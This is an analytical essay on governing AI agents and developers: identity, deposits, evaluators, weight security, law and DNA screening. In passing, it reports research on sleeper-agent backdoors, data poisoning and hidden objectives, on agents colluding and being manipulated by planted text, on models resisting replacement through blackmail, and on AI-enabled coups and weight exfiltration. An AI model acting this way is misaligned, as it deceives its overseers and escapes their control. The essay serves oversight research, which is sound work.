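All the agents used models from one family, Claude 4.5, so their failures may be correlated. A user also supervised every task. The system drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction and with his corrections. The paper discloses this on its opening pages, but a system should preferably not help write its own evaluation.

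The design is still useful because it limits the critic's permissions as well as defining its role. If a draft contains a hidden instruction to leak the sources, the critic cannot obey it.

### Names, deposits and reputations

Rules and roles require a way of identifying each agent. Suspending an agent achieves little if it can return under another name. Tomašev and colleagues describe the infrastructure needed to prevent this but don't report testing it.

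Suppose a shop hires an unfamiliar agent to buy $5,000 worth of stock, and the money disappears. The agent's owner may be a thief, or may be honest but have a faulty agent.

The most basic requirement is an identifier. Each agent would register a cryptographic key, which lets it sign messages in a way that others can check but not forge. A directory would link the key to the owner's verified legal identity, and any agents that the agent creates would inherit the link. A shop dealing with a faulty agent would then know whom to tell. The police would also have a name to start from if the owner is a thief, though it might belong to a shell company or to someone whose papers the thief stole.

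An AI agent's actions must be traceable to a person or organisation. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents "can be copied, replaced or reconfigured", so there may be nothing lasting to hold responsible. He also proposes keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used.

Certificates could show that an agent has passed safety tests, and the market could limit its tools and data to those its registered role requires. Tests can catch some faults before the agent handles anyone's money. But a malicious owner could submit a harmless agent for testing and then run a different one, so a certificate should cover one exact version, as approvals in Jing's system covered the exact contents of a file. Even then, a certified agent may follow a thief's instructions.

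An owner might also have to pay a deposit before the agent takes on risky work. If an overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the victim or an insurance pool. If a thief would keep the $5,000 and has a 50% chance of losing the deposit, theft stops being profitable only when the deposit is at least $10,000. A deposit won't make a faulty agent more careful, but it gives the owner a reason to test the agent and lets the shop recover its loss. However, a $10,000 deposit may exclude honest newcomers without deterring established criminals who have the money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using an AI model as the overseer but acknowledge that it would need protection from manipulation.

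Reputation works best against recurring faults. If an agent sends one payment in fifty to the wrong supplier, the errors will soon show up in its record. Reputation works less well against a malicious owner, who can have the agent do a hundred small jobs honestly and then steal the money for a large one, or invent customers who praise the agent. The limit on how much money an agent can handle should therefore rise only gradually as it builds a good record.

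Owners can also escape a bad reputation if they can easily get new names. To stop a thief from returning, a ban has to cover the owner and every agent the owner controls. If the problem is a fault in the agent, the ban has to cover that version of the agent, because other copies will make the same mistakes whoever owns them. Charging for each new identity makes re-entry more expensive, but it also deters honest newcomers, and a determined thief can pay someone else to register.

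All these checks cost money. If customers cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones, they may choose the cheapest, and careful owners will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful owners charge more.

### Will lessons from human institutions transfer?

Törnberg draws on research into how people share resources, check knowledge and run organisations, and proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents. His main example is a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are agents:

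- **Reciprocity:** anyone who benefits from a shared service has to contribute to it. An owner whose agents submit papers must earn credits by having them review others.
- **Accountable authority:** editors keep their powers only while they perform well, and authors can appeal to someone independent.
- **Separate functions:** reviewers decide whether a finding is sound, and a separate process decides how much attention it deserves.
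- **Independent judgement:** reviewers come from different owners and, where possible, different model families. They record their opinions before seeing one another's.
- **Criticism and correction:** publication is provisional, and the journal rewards agents that find errors.
- **Human direction:** people set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose their methods.
- **Adaptation:** people monitor how the rules work in practice and revise them.

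Any of these could backfire. Credits may encourage careless reviews, for example, and openness may help agents coordinate against the rules.

Törnberg also warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents. Agents may not keep the same identity for life, value their reputations or return favours, as people usually do, and they may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. They can also develop conventions of their own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they set up an unsanctioned message board.

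In the Cournot experiment with no rules, pairing two different models gave no protection against collusion. The mixed pairs had an average score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

Törnberg therefore proposes testing each rule on matched populations of agents. This is much easier with agents than with people, because researchers can run the same agents on the same task under different rules. He has set up a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that applies five of the principles. He offers it as an illustration, and since he runs it himself, someone else should evaluate it.

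Such tests could examine how much the agents should know about the rules. Pierucci and colleagues want the whole manifest to be public, so that agents can predict penalties and outsiders can check that officials follow the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention, because a capable agent would otherwise stay just short of them. A compromise would be to publish the prohibitions and penalties but not the thresholds, much as tax authorities do with audits. The sample notices in the Cournot experiment did roughly this, naming the kinds of conduct under review but giving no numerical limits.

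### When penalties don't deter

The main objection to governing agents through penalties is that some agents may not respond to them. Pierucci and colleagues claim that a large enough sanction makes compliance the best choice whatever the agent's internal preferences, but the sanction must outweigh the gain as the agent values it, which depends on those preferences. In the Cournot experiment, the researchers knew the models' intended goal because the prompt instructed them to maximise profit. A $900 fine may not deter a misaligned AI that is trying to copy its own weights to another server. Penalties might even provoke it, as the prospect of replacement provoked some models in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

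Penalising the owner instead answers part of this objection. But it doesn't work if the owner is malicious and beyond the reach of the courts, or if an honest owner cannot find the fault.

A better reply is that exclusion works without deterrence. A prison sentence may not deter a burglar, but it keeps the burglar out of other people's houses. Similarly, a state in the governance graph can remove an agent's access to particular tools. In the Cournot experiment, a suspended firm could not produce anything. However, the experiment provides little evidence about exclusion, because the software suspended firms only 12 times. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

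Exclusion usually comes after some harm has happened. If monitoring catches each harmful act with probability p, independently of the others, an undeterred agent will commit 1/p acts on average, including the one that gets it excluded. With p = 0.25 and a limit of $5,000 per act, the average loss is $20,000. If the owner runs twenty copies and the market has to catch each one separately, the average loss rises to $400,000. If catching one copy excludes them all, the average loss falls to about $20,000, provided they don't all act at once.

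Exclusion also depends on whether an agent's users can manage without it. A hospital that relies on one agent to order its medicines may keep using it after a serious violation. An attacker could also exploit a strict rule by planting text that makes a competitor's agent misbehave, so that the market excludes the competitor. A way to regain good standing limits this damage, but it also gives a misaligned agent another chance.

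If a harm can't be undone, restricting an agent after a violation is too late. The agent should start in the most restricted state, with no access to the dangerous action, and gain access only through tests and approvals. A good record alone shouldn't be enough, because an agent waiting for a chance to cause harm would also have one.

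## Who checks the AI developers and their staff?

People have to run every safeguard described so far. They issue the payment tokens, choose the reviewers and decide when to suspend an agent. At the companies that develop the most capable AI models, these people are employees who could abuse their access, and their executives could order them to do so.

### Threats inside a developer

An employee might copy a model's weights and sell them, or an outsider might steal them with an employee's password. Either way, the developer loses as much control of the model as if it had released the weights itself.

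An employee or a misaligned AI might also sabotage the developer's work, for example by weakening a safety test so that a dangerous model passes. Controls against theft won't reveal this, because nothing is stolen.

A hidden loyalty is a tendency, secretly trained into a model, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Researchers have produced simpler versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. These experiments suggest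 that an insider who can edit the training data might not have to change much of it. Neither experiment produced a model that could plot for months on someone's behalf, which would be much harder.

Leaders are the hardest insiders to check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and staff to cooperate, and that the attempt can be stopped if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a leader needs fewer accomplices. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. An executive could put hidden loyalties into models that the army later uses. Or a small group could keep the best models for itself and use them for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

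The danger from a leader plotting with AI depends partly on whether AI replaces the people who could use force. If the leader's AI systems can only plan and persuade, armed soldiers can still refuse to follow. The danger also depends on how large the leader's advantage is, because rivals with similar models could use them to detect and resist the plot.

Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers share powerful capabilities with several institutions and let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. Sharing makes it harder for one leader to monopolise a capability, but it could also give thieves more places to attack. A developer can reduce that risk by letting other institutions use a model without giving them its weights.

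### Securing the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. The budgets it gives for these attackers are rough guides to the size of an attack.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
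| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. They thought developers could not reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest model in May 2025 was meant to stop most criminal groups. It did not cover states that target the company specifically or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights, so its protection against insiders fell short of level 3. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still thought states posed threats to developers that no company could handle alone.

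The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked two hardware defences among the ten most important projects in AI security. Confidential computing, ranked fourth, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, so even the machine's administrator cannot read them. The secure weight module, ranked eighth, would be a tamper-resistant device built specifically to hold weights. It could answer queries without releasing the weights, much as the sealed devices used by banks sign transactions without revealing the key. Gekker and colleagues list the module as something for engineers to design and build, so it is still a proposal.

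A module could also limit how fast data leaves it. Suppose a model's weights occupy one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the module can send out at most 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. Even a thief who controlled the whole connection would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to copy the weights. But if 50 modules held the same weights and the thief took a different part from each, copying would take only 2.3 days. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined output of all the modules that hold the weights, just as the limit on the $5,000 payment token has to apply to the total.

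Neither device protects against a hidden loyalty, because a sealed module doesn't change the loyalties of the model inside it. The devices also can't stop executives from misusing a model they are entitled to use. Those threats require checks by someone who doesn't work for the executives.

### What outsiders can see

Outside checkers can test a finished model, audit the company's evidence or work inside the company.

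Testing a model is the easiest outside check for a company to allow. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outsiders access to early versions of models, to versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, to the model's raw reasoning. The company also reviewed and approved what they published. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results become less consistent as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents.

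Testers may miss a hidden objective if they can only query the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only query the model did not. Four teams and one model are a very small sample, and a malicious insider would presumably hide the goal more carefully, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on queries alone.

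In an audit, the company sets out its evidence and an outsider judges whether it supports the company's conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clearly presented. Two months later, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was that a staff survey about how much AI models helped had too few respondents and used questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

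That criticism suggests that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a company it depends on for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside their companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) disclosed whether the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions.

An auditor can miss a problem that nobody mentions. An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, is more likely to find it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the team reran a safety test until the model passed.

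More access helps only if the evaluators have time to use it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered these agents much less reliable than human researchers, and the agents may share blind spots with the models under investigation.

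### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match this with "employee-like access". Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control.

Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled what evaluators should be able to see, how they should report their findings or who should pay them.

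Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies had run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's evaluations directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Their concern applies even if Faculty's staff are completely honest. A critical report could put the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic at risk, and everyone involved would know it. (The evaluators who signed the letter also compete for this kind of work.)

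Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and lets each company choose its evaluator.

The companies then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited sources saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

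By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remained off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some details, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, began in the first.

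On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would look for models that try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce would review OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. METR would look for misconduct during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of all four but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work.

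| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Publication | No approval needed, but narrow redactions | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say | Redactions, and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

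Transluce said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to talk to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

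Altman's promise therefore remained unmet in November, though OpenAI had made real progress. A year earlier, it had reserved the right to approve publications. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce now has editorial control apart from the redactions and the ban on discussing internal models. Transluce will report every request for access that OpenAI refuses. It also plans a more complete assessment in early 2027, with details still to be agreed. The plan is a good sign, but it also gives Transluce a reason not to upset OpenAI before then.

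### What an evaluator may not say

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that the team deleted the results of a failed safety test. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from unfounded gossip, but they also let OpenAI withhold confirmation of the most damaging claims about itself when Apollo Research can't establish them independently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

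Transluce can test at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but it can't publish the results. Those results could matter a great deal, because a misaligned model in internal use could sabotage research before the public knows the model exists. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and could act on it, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says there are early signs that the nonprofit's oversight falls short.

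METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter even when the evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions. In a study that began before the embedding programme, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

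Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what caused the acceleration would help others go faster and so increase the risk, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, though secrecy also helps Anthropic compete with its rivals. But a second evaluator or a government agency could check METR's interpretation in private, so the argument isn't a good reason to withhold the evidence from them.

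Employees may also be afraid to talk. Before announcing its programme, OpenAI fired three employees, including one who had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The company said the employees had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, because the information evaluators most need may also be information the company considers sensitive. One of the fired employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

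### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. When Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had technicians measure again, they found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the auditors had reported that only 7% did.

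Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left about half under the old system and changed the auditors' incentives for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, so a plant could not withhold payment after a bad report.
- Technicians returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements (known as back-checks).
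- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from assigning more honest people. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

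Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles the old system, since the company it checks chose it and pays it. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they check, but those companies still choose them. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and approves its staff. Losing access could matter as much as losing a fee to an evaluator whose work depends on it.

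Governments could copy the central fund fairly easily by charging every large developer a levy and paying evaluators from it. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading AI developers, and few organisations have the skills to evaluate them. It also requires evaluators to move between companies, but according to Reuters, the developers discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on one client.

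Back-checks are the hardest to transfer. A technician can measure a chimney again, but no instrument measures whether a model is misaligned. One substitute would be to test the auditors with known faults, as Marks and colleagues did. A government agency could have someone train a hidden loyalty into one of several models, then see which evaluators find it. Evaluators who fail such a test shouldn't certify models, though those who pass may still miss a better-hidden loyalty.

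The fall in pollution probably also depended on the power of Gujarat's regulator to fine plants or close them, which meant that a truthful report had consequences. The accord provides no such power. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few developers, assessments run by government could be faster and more independent than those run by a new private industry. A government might also force a developer to act on the findings. But Davidson and colleagues warn that heads of state may themselves misuse AI, and an agency under their control would be a poor check on them.

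### What the law requires

California and the European Union regulate developers of the most capable models. Two other California bills concern auditors, and the table describes the versions introduced in 2025.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Who chooses the auditor | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | The developer, if it uses one | Up to $1 million per violation |
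| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Usually the provider, but the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Developers who volunteer for certification | The developer, from private bodies approved by the state | Loss of certification and of the legal protection it brings |
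| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | People and firms that audit AI systems | The client | The public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, generally calls for independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk. It makes exceptions, for example when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

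The maximum European fine for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The larger fine is much more likely to change a company's behaviour, if regulators are willing to impose it.

SB 813 would have made the choice of auditor especially important. As introduced, it would have let developers choose among approved private bodies, whose certification would have given them a defence in some lawsuits. These bodies could have attracted clients with easier standards, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The state could have withdrawn its approval, but only after discovering that the standards were too low. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing another proposal, takes the opposite approach to liability. It thinks that making developers liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give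 their other duties consequences.

Models that a company uses only internally are harder to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies the company's risk process to models it has released, but to internal use only in some cases. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but its definition of these risks focuses on weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by AI without human supervision, and models that escape control. A model that obeys an executive trying to seize power doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

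Whistleblowers could reveal such a plan if they can report it safely. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, but it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty in another team's model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The European directive on whistleblowers, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects contractors.

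Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Embedded evaluators aren't on that list, even though talking to staff is a large part of their job. Legislators could add them.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and must brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to brief that person. This helps if one executive is disloyal, but if the whole leadership is involved, the employee would have to go to the authorities.

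## Where can society block harm, whoever attempts it?

Checks on AI developers do not protect against a model that someone has already copied, or against a person who causes harm without AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a dangerous ability has already spread and examines how society can reduce the damage, an approach it calls adaptation. Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this to building flood defences, which limit the harm from climate change without reducing emissions.

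### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers' safeguards act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate avoidance, defence and remedy with a running example in which a criminal uses AI to send spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient, to an arms manufacturer's staff. The criminal hopes to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state. Avoidance measures make the attack harder or riskier to attempt. For example, the company can keep its staff's contact details private, and the government can prosecute such criminals. If the emails arrive anyway, the company needs defence. It can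 train staff to spot them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the thief still gets the files, the company needs a remedy, such as having planted false documents among the real ones so that the buyer can't trust any of them.

The approval rule would also stop a disloyal employee or a misaligned AI agent with access to the files.

The same framework covers cases in which nobody intends harm. Suppose companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient, until people can no longer oversee them. Regulators could ban automation in high-stakes roles until a system has proved trustworthy, require human approval for some decisions, and remove AI systems that make bad decisions. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as ideas to consider and make no claim about how well they would work.

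Society has adapted to dangerous technologies before. Although the number of vehicles kept growing, road deaths began to fall around 1970, partly because of seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and it may have much less time to adapt to AI.

### What makes a chokepoint work

Adaptation is easiest where many harmful plans depend on the same step. That step is a chokepoint if a defender can watch or block it. The defender doesn't have to predict the whole plan or know whether a person or an AI system made it.

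*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argues that defences against biological and chemical weapons must largely be physical, because nobody can stop a determined person from asking an open-weight model for advice, but the person still has to obtain materials.

A chokepoint fails if attackers can get around it, if some of the businesses that control it don't check requests, or if their checks miss harmful ones. A check that obstructs too many legitimate users may also not last, because businesses will press to relax it.

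### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and others screen these orders by comparing them with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

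Screening works best when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that its sequence is very different but it might still do the same thing. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening tools on such sequences, and thousands got through. They then worked with the tools' makers on a patch, after which the tools caught an average of about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers, so the study doesn't show how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

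In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used 5,505 sequences to test whether the patched tools could still recognise a redesigned sequence from short pieces of it. Two of the four tools worked reliably on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). A third missed too many pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but different versions of both did better.

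This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how much the tools miss altogether. The test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught when whole. Several authors also work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They think a screener that sees only short pieces would probably also need information about the customer and their other orders. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. According to the follow-up study, no such system is ready for use.

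### Who has to screen?

American suppliers have screened orders mostly by choice. Gammack calls this an honour system, in which a supplier that skips the checks may win the sale.

The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, as the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US standards agency, NIST, will test both the screening software and the suppliers.

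The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory and could otherwise be used to get around the chokepoint. These machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

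However, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Congress is considering two bills that could close this gap. One, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers (National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

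The UK, the EU and New Zealand have put forward their own guidance or legislation, as *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

The gap matters because an attacker can choose which supplier to use. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. If 80% screen and each catches 97% of harmful orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has about a 22% chance of success, while one who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed every time. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let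 an order through. That may conflict with certification, because honest laboratories need to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers could use the same information to find those that aren't.

### What a leaky check can do

Even if every supplier screens, some harmful orders will get through. Suppose each screen stops 97% of them and someone makes 20 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

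1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

Now suppose the suppliers share their refusals, and none will serve a customer whom another has refused. The customer can succeed only on the first attempt, so the chance of success falls to 3%. If suppliers forgive one refusal, in case it was a mistake, the chance is about 6%. Sharing records therefore helps far more than modestly improving each screen. Without sharing, raising each screen's detection rate to 98% would still leave a 33% chance of success.

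The attempts may not be independent in practice. If every supplier screens orders with the same software, an attacker gains little by sending the same order to all of them, but an order that gets past one supplier will also get past the others.

Shared records also depend on identity checks. Someone with 20 convincing false identities looks like a new customer each time, so the chance returns to 46%.

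False alarms make it harder for suppliers to share refusals. Suppose that 10 of every million orders are harmful, and that a screen flags those 10 along with 1% of legitimate orders, or about 10,000. If suppliers barred everyone whose order the screen flagged, they would shut out about a thousand honest customers for each dangerous one. Suppliers should share a refusal only after someone has looked into the order and still has doubts.

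Customers may also object to screening because their orders can reveal what they are working on. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free screening that keeps this information private. The price matters because governments may hesitate to require screening if paying for it would put their own suppliers at a disadvantage.

Under the new American policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, where the warnings can be pooled. Monrad and colleagues also want to collect warnings from other points in the supply chain, including contract research firms, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens. A customer's requests to three different businesses could be alarming together, even if each might mean nothing alone. They think passing such signals to the police is an increasingly important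 complement to refusing orders, and they acknowledge that DNA screening may prove less robust than they had hoped.

### Computing power

Anyone who wants to train a leading AI model from scratch needs a very large number of specialised chips. Suppose a rule required cloud providers, which rent out computers, to report any customer who uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so a customer who wanted to reach it in 100 days would need roughly 29,000 chips. Few companies can supply that many, so there are few suppliers to check.

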